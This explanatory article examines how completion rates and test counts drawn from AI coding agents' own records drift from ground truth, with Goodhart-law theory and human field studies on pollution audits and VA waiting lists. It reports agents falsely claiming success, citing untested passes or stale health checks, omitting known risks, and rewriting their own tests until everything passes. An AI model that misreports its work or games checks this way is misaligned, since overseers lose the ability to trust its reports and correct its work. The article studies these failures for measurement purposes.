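# Self-reported metrics from AI agents and how they drift from ground truth

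## How an agent's own records become a metric

Self-reported metrics are figures about an AI agent's work, such as a completion rate or a count of passing tests, that a team computes from records the agent wrote or could have changed. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and decides when to accept its work. Developers now hand agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and often read little more than the closing message. A team with hundreds of tasks a week may not read even that, and may instead use a script to turn the messages into a percentage on a dashboard.

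The percentage is a proxy for what the team cares about, which is how many of the tasks succeeded. To learn that, the team needs ground truth, meaning the actual state of the work as established by a source outside the agent's control. Every engineering organisation uses proxies, and many work well enough, but this one is unusual because the agent being measured also keeps the records used to calculate it.

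### One task, from event to decision

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between real developers and coding agents, describes an agent that had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project) that conflicted with other code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But that branch was in the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request had not changed.

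The merge, the test run and the push are events. Events produce artifacts, meaning anything the work leaves behind, such as code, tests, logs, commit messages, status fields and reports. A script that computes a metric can read only the artifacts, which in this case had several different writers.

| Step | Record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Log of commands and their output | Harness |
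| Artifact | Merge commit, with its time and branch | Version control, though the agent picks the branch and words the commit message |
| Artifact | 225 passing tests | A test runner that the agent started; in many projects also an outside test service |
| Artifact | "Done" | Agent |
| Artifact | Pull request still in conflict | Code-hosting service |
| Metric | Task complete, or task open | A script, from whichever artifact it reads |
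| Decision | Accept the work or send it back | Human, harness or a second model |

A script would count this task as complete if it read the agent's closing message, but as open if it read the status of the pull request. The user happened to look at the pull request, saw the conflicts and objected. The agent then traced the mistake and pushed to the right place. If the user hadn't looked, the task would have remained a false success, meaning one that the agent claimed to have completed but hadn't.

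The most important distinction in the table is between the harness's log and the agent's prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) bases its study of 5,851 developer sessions on this distinction. The agent writes its plan and its work report, which describes what it did and what it established. The harness records each tool call as it happens, and the agent has no control over the wording. Teams often keep the report and discard the log, even though the finished code cannot replace the log. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that an agent that wrote plausible code and an agent that reproduced a paper's result can leave identical repositories, and only evidence from the run can distinguish them. Of the systems in that survey, 83% release their code, while 38% release execution traces and the random seeds an outsider would need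 to repeat the run.

Some of an agent's records are already metrics when it writes them. In its prompting guidance for Claude models, the AI company Anthropic suggests keeping a state file for long jobs. Its sample file lists 200 tests, of which 150 pass, 25 fail and 25 have not started. The file is a sensible way to let a later session pick up the work, but a dashboard could also use it to report "75% passing". The figure's only link to an actual test run would then be the agent's care in updating the file.

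The final decision may fall to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. An engineer at Anthropic who built such an arrangement found that agents reliably grade their own work too generously. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier, though it still took several rounds of tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work. That evaluator checked the work by clicking through the running application, whereas a judge that reads only the agent's report has no new evidence of whether the work succeeded.

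### Four ways for the figure to go wrong

The simplest failure is a false record. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The directory held ten, and the agent corrected the count in the project's state file after the user asked about it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich quote a report that "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent searched the text of the test files but never started a test runner. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that claimed a fix although both of the test suites it had to run came back as "unknown". Its own edit had broken a function that the test runner needed in order to start, so no test had produced a result.

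A record can also be accurate but describe an older version or a different object from the one the agent is reporting on. Yang and colleagues found an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The health check was real and its result was correct, but it named an earlier commit, and the old process was still running. In a second case, an agent reported that a fix was already on a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In such cases, the evidence may come from a tool that the agent cannot alter, but the agent links it to the task incorrectly.

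Selective reporting is harder to catch, since every sentence in the report may be accurate. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 37 repair tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had failed, what remained and which risks the agent had noticed at various points in the work. A model scored 92.7% on these questions when it read the full execution record, but 52.0% when it had only the agent's accumulated reports. In one session on Django, a web framework, the agent had worked out that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices under certain custom user models, but its reports did not convey this.

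Some loss of this kind is inevitable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich find that reports refer to about one action in eleven, but a typical session in their data has 59 actions and four claims in the report, and readers don't want a summary as long as the log. The result of Xu and colleagues is more troubling because the gap remains at 36.1 points for questions that two language models both rated as relevant to a supervisor (no human supervisors did the rating). The gap also remains when the work succeeds. It was 34.8 points at the end of the work on 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor change. A completion rate would correctly count all 30 as done but omit the open risks.

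Finally, the record may be true and complete while the check behind it measures the wrong thing. Gao describes a case in which Django's flush operation, which should force waiting text out at once, had no effect. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying stream received a flush at any point. A Qwen model put a flush inside the write operation. Its patch passed this test and the other official checks in the study, but an explicit flush still did nothing. The patch also caused a crash on output objects that accept writes but have no flush, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral, repaired the operation properly and got the same test results, so a pass rate on these tests can't distinguish the two patches, even if someone other than the agent computes it.

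That test came from the project's own developers. The risk is presumably greater with a self-authored test, meaning one written or maintained by the agent whose work it checks, because the agent can build the same misreading of the task into both the code and the test. Agents also pick convenient conditions for a check. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and saw it start in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang, but it still hung when the user tried it.

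A miscount, a stale health check, a short summary and a loose test can all occur without intent to deceive, as they do in honest human work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their data do not show intent. In several of their unsupported cases, the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. Intent would matter a great deal for predicting how an agent behaves under closer scrutiny, but a wrong record affects a completion rate in the same way with or without it.

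### What a reported success rate leaves out

Suppose a dashboard shows R, the share of tasks that agents report as done. Let v be the share of those reports that hold, and m the share of the remaining tasks that in fact succeeded, for example because the agent ran out of time after the fix was already in place. The true success rate T is then

T = R·v + (1 − R)·m

The identity follows from counting tasks. Out of N tasks, agents report R·N as done, and v·R·N of these actually succeeded. Of the other (1 − R)·N tasks, a share m also succeeded. Adding the two groups of successes and dividing by N gives the true success rate, T. The dashboard supplies only R. To measure v and m, the team needs ground truth, for instance from independent re-execution (a rerun), which means running the code and the checks again in an environment and by a process that the agent does not control.

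Setting m to zero simplifies matters, and there is some evidence from a small sample that m is low. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of the work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

With m at zero, two months might look like this:

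| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Reported done (R) | 92% | 95% |
| Reports that hold (v) | 82% | 75% |
| True success rate (T) | about 75% | about 71% |
| Gap between R and T | about 17 points | about 24 points |

The success rate on the dashboard rises by three points while the actual success rate falls by four. Out of every thousand tasks, the number that fail but are reported as successes grows from about 166 to about 238.

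Drift is this change over time in the gap between a metric and ground truth, here about seven points in a month. A constant bias is a much smaller problem. If the dashboard were always 17 points too high, a rise from 92% to 95% would still mean a real rise, from 75% to 78%, and the team could compare months, or learn the offset once and subtract it. A constant v has nearly the same effect. If v were 82% in both months, T would rise from 75.4% to 77.9%. Under drift, comparisons between months fail, and people use dashboards mainly to compare results over time. Comparisons between two agents in the same month also fail if their reports are not equally reliable.

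In the example, a small drop in v, from 82% to about 79%, would cancel the whole reported gain. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on m. Even if every task not reported as done had actually succeeded in both months, T would still fall from about 83% to about 76%. For T to stay level, m would have to rise from zero in month one to roughly 84% in month two. When agents report nearly every task as done, T depends almost entirely on v, which the dashboard doesn't show.

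A new model, a different mix of tasks or a new instruction to finish more work can each raise or lower v. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once it becomes a target, is one reason to worry more about a fall.

### Which team metrics rest on the agent's own records

*AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) lists thirteen example metrics for teams that use coding agents, each with its data source. Sorting some of these and a few other common metrics by who writes the input gives a rough idea of how exposed each is to drift.

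| Metric | Who writes the input | What the agent can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, from status fields or closing messages | Agent | The entire figure |
| Tests passed, from a progress file | Agent | The entire figure |
| Tests passed, from an outside test service | Test service | The tests, where it wrote or edited them |
| Tasks completed without intervention | Agent logs, plus the merge record | Whether anyone sees a reason to intervene |
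| Human overrides per task | Agent logs and review logs | Whether anyone sees a reason to override, and any entries it writes itself |
| Commits and pull requests created | Harness or version control | How many it makes, and how small |
| Pull requests merged | Code-hosting service, after a decision to merge | The summary that the reviewer reads |
| Time from merge to deployment | Version control and deployment system | Little |
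| Rollbacks and failed deployments | Deployment and incident systems | Little, beyond the quality of the work |

The override rate deserves more suspicion than it usually gets because people can only override what they notice, even though it looks like a human measure. If the user in the "Done" case had believed the message, the team would have logged one fewer override and one more completed task, and both figures would have improved. Mandl and Mandl warn that a low level of human intervention does not necessarily mean higher quality or lower risk.

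Counts that the harness keeps are accurate as counts. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, exports the number of sessions, commits and pull requests created, and the agent does not write these numbers itself. But the agent does make the commits, and *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) notes that such totals easily grow when an agent splits its work into many small changes. Bhati adds that "tasks completed" depends on who defines completion. A separate Anthropic dashboard reports merged pull requests and the share of suggested edits that users accept. These figures normally change only after someone other than the agent has made a decision, so their reliability depends on how well that person reviewed the work.

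Bhati proposes a stricter unit, the production-qualified change. A change counts only if it passes every gate required for its level of risk, such as tests, review and a security scan. Counting changes when the checks finish, rather than when the agent stops, is a clear improvement over counting closing messages. But the agent may still write the checks itself, and if the only functional gate is a test it wrote, the metric is still largely self-reported.

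Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Position* between signals that the system around a coding agent can rewrite, such as tests, and signals it cannot, such as human review comments and business outcomes. In a system they built, the agent writes and maintains the style rules and scoring rubrics that constrain it. They also sort signals by speed. Tests and type checks return within seconds or minutes. Reverted changes, incidents and customer complaints are closest to ground truth, but they take days or weeks to arrive, and by then it is often hard to tell which change caused them.

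## Why a measure weakens when the measured party controls it

The idea that a measure weakens under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted account of the remark, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. He also calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in 1997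 into the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, arrived at a similar law in the same decade. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this alongside Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. A department could raise its rate by leaving complaints unrecorded until it had solved them, and outsiders could hardly check because nobody else recorded complaints. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to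 other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed, so the measure distorted sentencing as well as the crime figures.

A coding agent that maintains its own status file is in much the same position as the police department, since it both does the work and records the results. But the pressure on the agent comes from how people train and select it. Developers reward models for passing checks during training, and teams keep the models and prompts whose results look best. Both practices push the metric up, whether or not the agent can be said to want a good score.

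### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. These often occur together but call for different remedies, so knowing only that the law applies doesn't help a team decide what to fix.

Regressional error arises whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, because they select for luck as well as quality. Suppose twenty agents try to speed up the same function, and a team keeps the version with the shortest measured time. Part of that version's lead probably comes from having happened to run when the machine was less busy.

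A small model shows the size of the effect. Let Q be the true quality of a piece of work and Z the noise in its measurement, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of each other. The proxy score is P = Q + Z. Now take a piece of work with a score of 2. Q and Z have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the expected quality is 1. About 8% of the work with this score is in fact of below-average quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero becomes

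E[Q | P = p] = p · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 3, the expected quality at a score of 2 falls from 1 to 0.5. So a metric can drift because the measurement has become noisier, even if no one games it. In this model, a higher score still always means higher expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, describes regressional error as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction (halving the score when the noise variance is 1). But the correction requires both variances, which a team can learn only by comparing scores with ground truth.

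Extremal error occurs when selection pushes the work outside the range where people first observed the relationship between measure and goal, and the relationship no longer holds. Suppose that in a company's existing code, shorter functions have fewer bugs. A team that always keeps the rewrite with the shortest functions will end up with thousands of one-line functions that nobody can follow. The company had no code like this when it noticed the pattern. A measure can also behave differently past a threshold. A monitoring tool that ignores timed-out requests gives accurate response times for a healthy service, but when the service is failing, the slowest requests drop out of the average, so the figure may improve as the service gets worse. A team that picked server settings by this figure could choose the ones that cause the most timeouts.

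Causal error happens when someone acts on a measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks the measure's link to the goal. For example, projects with many tests may have fewer bugs because careful developers write both more tests and better code. If so, telling an agent to add 500 tests will raise the count without adding the care that produced the correlation. In the simplest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the figure directly, like a teacher who changes grades. An agent does this when it writes "passing" next to a test in its progress file, whether or not it believes the test passes. This seems the most worrying causal case for self-reported metrics, because it takes only one edit.

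Adversarial error involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the story of colonial authorities in India who supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. An agent rewarded for closing issues might likewise open trivial issues and close them. It is often unclear what goals, if any, a coding agent has, but training that reinforces the runs with the most closed issues could produce the same behaviour either way.

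### Effort moves to what the metric covers

Rewarding an accurate measure of one part of a job can make the work as a whole worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard economic account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In the main version of their model, a worker has several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort across them. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker moves effort to it from the others. Strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure therefore draw effort away from the rest. The best contract can then be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, as opponents of incentives based on educational testing had argued.

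The model describes people who want pay and dislike effort, so it applies only partly to language models. But an agent has a limited number of steps and can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and training that rewards passing tests will favour runs that use those resources to pass tests. Error handling, readable code and a frank account of the remaining risks need the same resources, so this unmeasured work can suffer even if nobody falsifies anything.

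Holmström and Milgrom also treat the grouping of tasks into jobs as a way to control incentives. In software, for example, one agent might write the code and another the tests. That would remove the direct conflict of interest, although two copies of the same model could still misread a task in the same way.

### When optimising a proxy does harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) try to define exactly when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy unhackable if the expected true reward can never fall when the proxy's expected value rises. More formally, a proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one has the higher proxy value and the other has the higher true value.

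In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't score better by doing something the owner likes less. Cleaning the kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward, which can't outweigh the loss of a room that the proxy counts.

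The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with certainty, gives a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 and the kitchen with certainty gives a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any randomised policy, and the true reward distinguishes between policies at all, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. A constant proxy is safe to optimise but useless, because no change in policy can raise it.

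The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because for a finite list of policies there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that still carries some information. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected statement of the conditions. The definition is also very strict, because one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would ever move between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes a more practical test. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts optimising for that proxy as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy did. A software team could similarly check whether an agent tuned to raise its completion rate now does worse work than before.

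Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimisation. They studied chat model training, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then optimise a language model for a high predicted score. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for ground truth and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the score it received from the proxy kept rising, while its score from the stand-in rose and then fell.

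One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original distribution. The true gain followed

true gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the entire gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the damage. Since independent normal noise alone can't make the true score fall, they attribute the decline mainly to extremal error. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate the proxy. Current agents are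 far more capable, so these curves are better read as history than as a forecast.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that methods with no separate reward model also over-optimise, and that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning describes them well. The decline therefore does not depend on having a separate reward model.

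*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is very large. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, an extremely high score still indicates high quality. But suppose the measure is a count of passing tests, and a faulty script occasionally duplicates a trivial test ten thousand times. The highest counts will then come almost entirely from the script. Depending on how such errors are distributed, optimizing the measure further can either do nothing for the goal or harm it.

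*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows in an idealised model that the best achievable gain from optimising a proxy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks making things worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted dependence on M, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings. If anything similar holds for engineering metrics, collecting more ground truth helps, but with steeply diminishing returns.

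### When the agent rewrites the check

In all of these results the measure stays fixed while someone optimises against it. A coding agent often maintains the tests along with the code, so the measure changes too. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao et al., 2026) studies agents that rewrite both a program and its tests over many rounds of improvement. A pass may then reflect a real improvement, easier test cases, a lower threshold, or a mistake that the code and the tests share. In the experiments, agents' scores on their own tests stayed high even for programs that played video games worse than random play.

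Guo and colleagues state a limit on what any acceptance rule can achieve in this situation. The derivation is short. Call a new version good if it is no worse than the current one, and bad if it is worse. A gate is any rule that accepts or rejects the new version, and here it may use only evidence that the agent can see, such as test results, logs and the agent's report. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of this evidence for good versions and P₋ the distribution for bad ones. Let A be the set of all evidence that leads the gate to accept. The false rejection rate α is the probability that a good version produces evidence outside A, and the false acceptance rate β is the probability that a bad version produces evidence inside A:

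α = 1 − P₊(A)

β = P₋(A)

Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. "The evidence falls in A" is one such event, so the expression in brackets can't exceed TV. It follows that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

A gate that sometimes decides at random can't beat this bound either, because its error rates are averages of the error rates of gates that never do. The bound is the best possible, because a gate that accepts exactly the evidence that is more likely to come from a good version than from a bad one reaches it.

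Suppose that 95% of good versions and 75% of bad ones pass all the agent's tests, and that the gate's only input is whether a version passes them all. The total variation distance (TV) between good and bad versions on this input is then 0.2, so any gate's two error rates must sum to at least 0.8, and at least one must be 0.4 or more. A gate that accepts every passing version achieves the minimum sum of 0.8, because it rejects 5% of good versions and accepts 75% of bad ones. If 80% of all versions are good, this gate reduces the share of bad versions from 20% to about 16% among those it accepts.

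Reading the same evidence more carefully doesn't overcome this limit, because the bound covers every possible rule for turning evidence into a decision. The limit also applies to an LLM judge, unless it gathers new evidence by trying the software itself. Even then, Guo and colleagues point out, the new evidence helps only to the extent that it makes good and bad versions easier to tell apart in ways that matter once the software is in use.

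The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to AI agents, so the same inequality holds for hidden tests and human reviewers, with whatever TV their evidence provides. Self-authored tests are a special concern because the agent can reduce TV as it works. For example, suppose that 95% of good versions and 25% of bad versions pass a set of tests. In each round, the agent changes the tests in half of the failing runs until those runs pass. It leaves all the code alone, so the share of good versions stays at four in five.

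| Rounds of test edits | Good versions that pass | Bad versions that pass | TV | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 25% | 0.70 | 81% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 62.5% | 0.35 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 81.3% | 0.175 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 90.6% | 0.088 | 97.6% |

After three rounds the pass rate has risen by almost 17 points, although the quality of the software has not changed. The gap between the pass rate and the true share of good versions has grown from 1 point to nearly 18, which is drift as defined earlier. The figures are invented, and a real agent would also repair some of the code. But failing runs come disproportionately from bad versions, so edits that only remove failures erase most of the difference in pass rate between good and bad versions.

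If the edits continue, every version eventually passes and the agent always reports success. Such a report carries no information about success. Good and bad versions both produce it with probability 1, so TV is 0 and the two errors of any gate based on it sum to at least 1, no better than accepting everything unseen. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If a share g of all versions is good, then

P(good | "success") = (1 · g) / (1 · g + 1 · (1 − g)) = g

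If an agent always reports success, a reader who believed that 60% of the versions were good should still believe 60% after reading the report. In the identity for the true success rate, R is 100% and T equals v, so a dashboard showing 100% is equally compatible with a true rate of 90% and one of 30%. An agent that reports success 95% of the time is just as uninformative if the other 5% of its reports are unrelated to how the work turned out. Real agents can come close to always reporting success. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that claimed an improvement in all 54 work cycles, although 56% of them brought no measured gain.

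The verdict in such a case is uninformative, but the rest of the report may still be useful, for instance if it names the files that changed or quotes the output of a command. A dashboard that keeps only the status field discards those details.

### What the theory leaves open

These arguments give reasons to expect a gap between reported and true success, but they don't show how large it is. The bound of Guo and colleagues depends on TV, which someone has to estimate by comparing the agent's evidence with ground truth for a sample of good and bad work. With a TV of 0.9, the errors of a well-chosen gate could sum to as little as 0.1. Guo and colleagues say that their result does not make self-written evidence uninformative in every case. For example, an agent might write a demanding test from a clear specification, and that test would separate good work from bad quite well.

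The bound also treats both errors as equally bad, though few teams would. A team that maintains a payment system may reject a lot of good work to keep out one bad change, while a team building a prototype may accept some bad changes to avoid rejecting good work. The multitask model predicts which way effort moves, but the amount has to be measured. The curves for reward models come from scoring single answers to prompts, so their coefficients can't be carried over to an agent's status reports.

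Measures known to be flawed can still be worth using. In the regressional example, work with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1, which is half the score but well above the 0 expected of work picked at random. The experiments of Gao and colleagues also show real gains from optimising a flawed proxy, up to the peak. Holmström, whose multitask result is the classic warning about strong incentives, is also known for the informativeness principle. As MIT Sloan summarises it, an ideal contract should link pay to every outcome that could provide information about what the worker did. For agents, this favours keeping a noisy signal and weighting it suitably.

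Guo and colleagues take this approach. In their proposed system, the agent still writes and runs its own tests, but it can no longer accept its work based on those tests alone.

Self-authored tests are more informative when they fail than when they pass. In the example with a TV of 0.2, 5% of good versions and 25% of bad versions fail at least one of the agent's tests. If four in five versions are good, a pass lowers the probability that a version is bad only from 20% to about 16%, but a failure raises it to about 56%. A team can therefore treat a failure as a serious warning even if it gives a pass very little weight.

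## Field studies of people and firms that report on themselves

Researchers and inspectors have compared figures that factories, a hospital and human programmers reported about themselves with better evidence. The comparisons give some idea of how wide the gap can become, and the factory study also tested a way to narrow it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

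*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. Before it began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the readings were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping samples.

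The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a treatment group. The researchers chose an auditor at random for each plant in this group and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

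Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors of the untreated plants did not know that this might happen. Combining the study's estimates gives the following shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditor's report | Repeat measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
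| Treatment group | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The treatment removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old arrangement, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting notice. They did this even for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a reading costs less than taking one.

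Some firms audited plants in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The table also shows that reported compliance was almost 18 points lower in the treatment group, although actual compliance was, if anything, slightly higher. Without the repeat measurements, the reported figures would have made the reform look like a failure.

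Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The decline came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The estimated decline in pollution also depends partly on a few untreated plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because they faced serious penalties if their records were accurate. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

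The experiment tested random assignment, central pay, repeat measurement and the accuracy bonus together, so it can't separate their effects. The bonus may have mattered, because the pollution levels that treatment auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But everyone in the treatment group got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. A software team that copies only the repeat measurements therefore can't count on an 80% reduction.

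### Waiting lists at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

In the early 2010s, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a health system for military veterans, had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days, which it included in employees' performance contracts. The director of its Phoenix hospital claimed in a self-assessment that 50% of new patients in 2013 had received a primary care appointment within 14 days, up from 32% the year before. The self-assessment contributed to a rating that earned the director a pay rise and an $8,495 award. The department later rescinded both.

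The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, checked such claims against random samples of appointments. The table combines results from its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (May 2014), and its final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (August 2014).

| Primary care in Phoenix, 2013 | Recorded or claimed | Inspectors' finding |
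|---|---|---|
| Average wait of new patients (226 sampled) | 24 days | 115 days |
| New patients who waited more than 14 days (same sample) | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days (August) | 50% | 16% |
| All patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted (June to August) | 86% | 59% |

For new patients, most of the error arose before the system began counting the wait, which it did when a scheduler created an appointment or put the patient on the official electronic list. Staff instead kept many requests on paper printouts in their desks for days or weeks, much as Campbell's police departments left complaints unrecorded. The inspectors found about 1,400 veterans on the official list and over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on it.

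For established patients, the recorded wait began on the date the patient wanted to be seen. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors inspectors asked, 30 said they based this date on the available appointments. A scheduler would find the next free slot and enter its date as the patient's preference, which made the recorded wait zero. Eleven staff said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been instructed to, by rebooking the same slot with a later desired date. Some of them acknowledged pressure to meet the goals. But ten of the 30 said they were taught to enter dates this way, and only about 53% of primary care schedulers had finished the required training, so bad habits probably account for some of the errors.

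The reported figures drifted from actual waits as the practices spread. The director's main target for 2013 was the number of days until a doctor's third free appointment, a common measure of access. Between February and May, the average for new patients fell from 111 days to about 18. In those months the hospital began to use the electronic list in primary care, and schedulers held back requests instead of booking them. The Phoenix chief of primary care wrote "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" to a colleague when a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut its waits so far.

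The same chief noticed in early 2014 that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50% to 35%. He attributed the drop to clerks becoming more efficient at taking people off the waiting list. As in Gujarat, an improvement in practice seems to have made the reported figure worse.

Complaints to the inspectors' hotline, mainly from two doctors from the hospital, brought the case to light. Inspectors searched records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care, interviewed schedulers and went through more than a million emails. They couldn't always tell who had altered an entry, because parts of the scheduling system's audit trail were switched off. They found 28 clinically significant delays, six of them in patients who had died, but could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

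The VA Office of Inspector General had already published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and a 2010 internal memorandum had described many of the same tricks. Yet the 14-day goal stayed in performance contracts until after the interim report. Knowing that a figure is unreliable evidently does little good while people's pay still depends on it.

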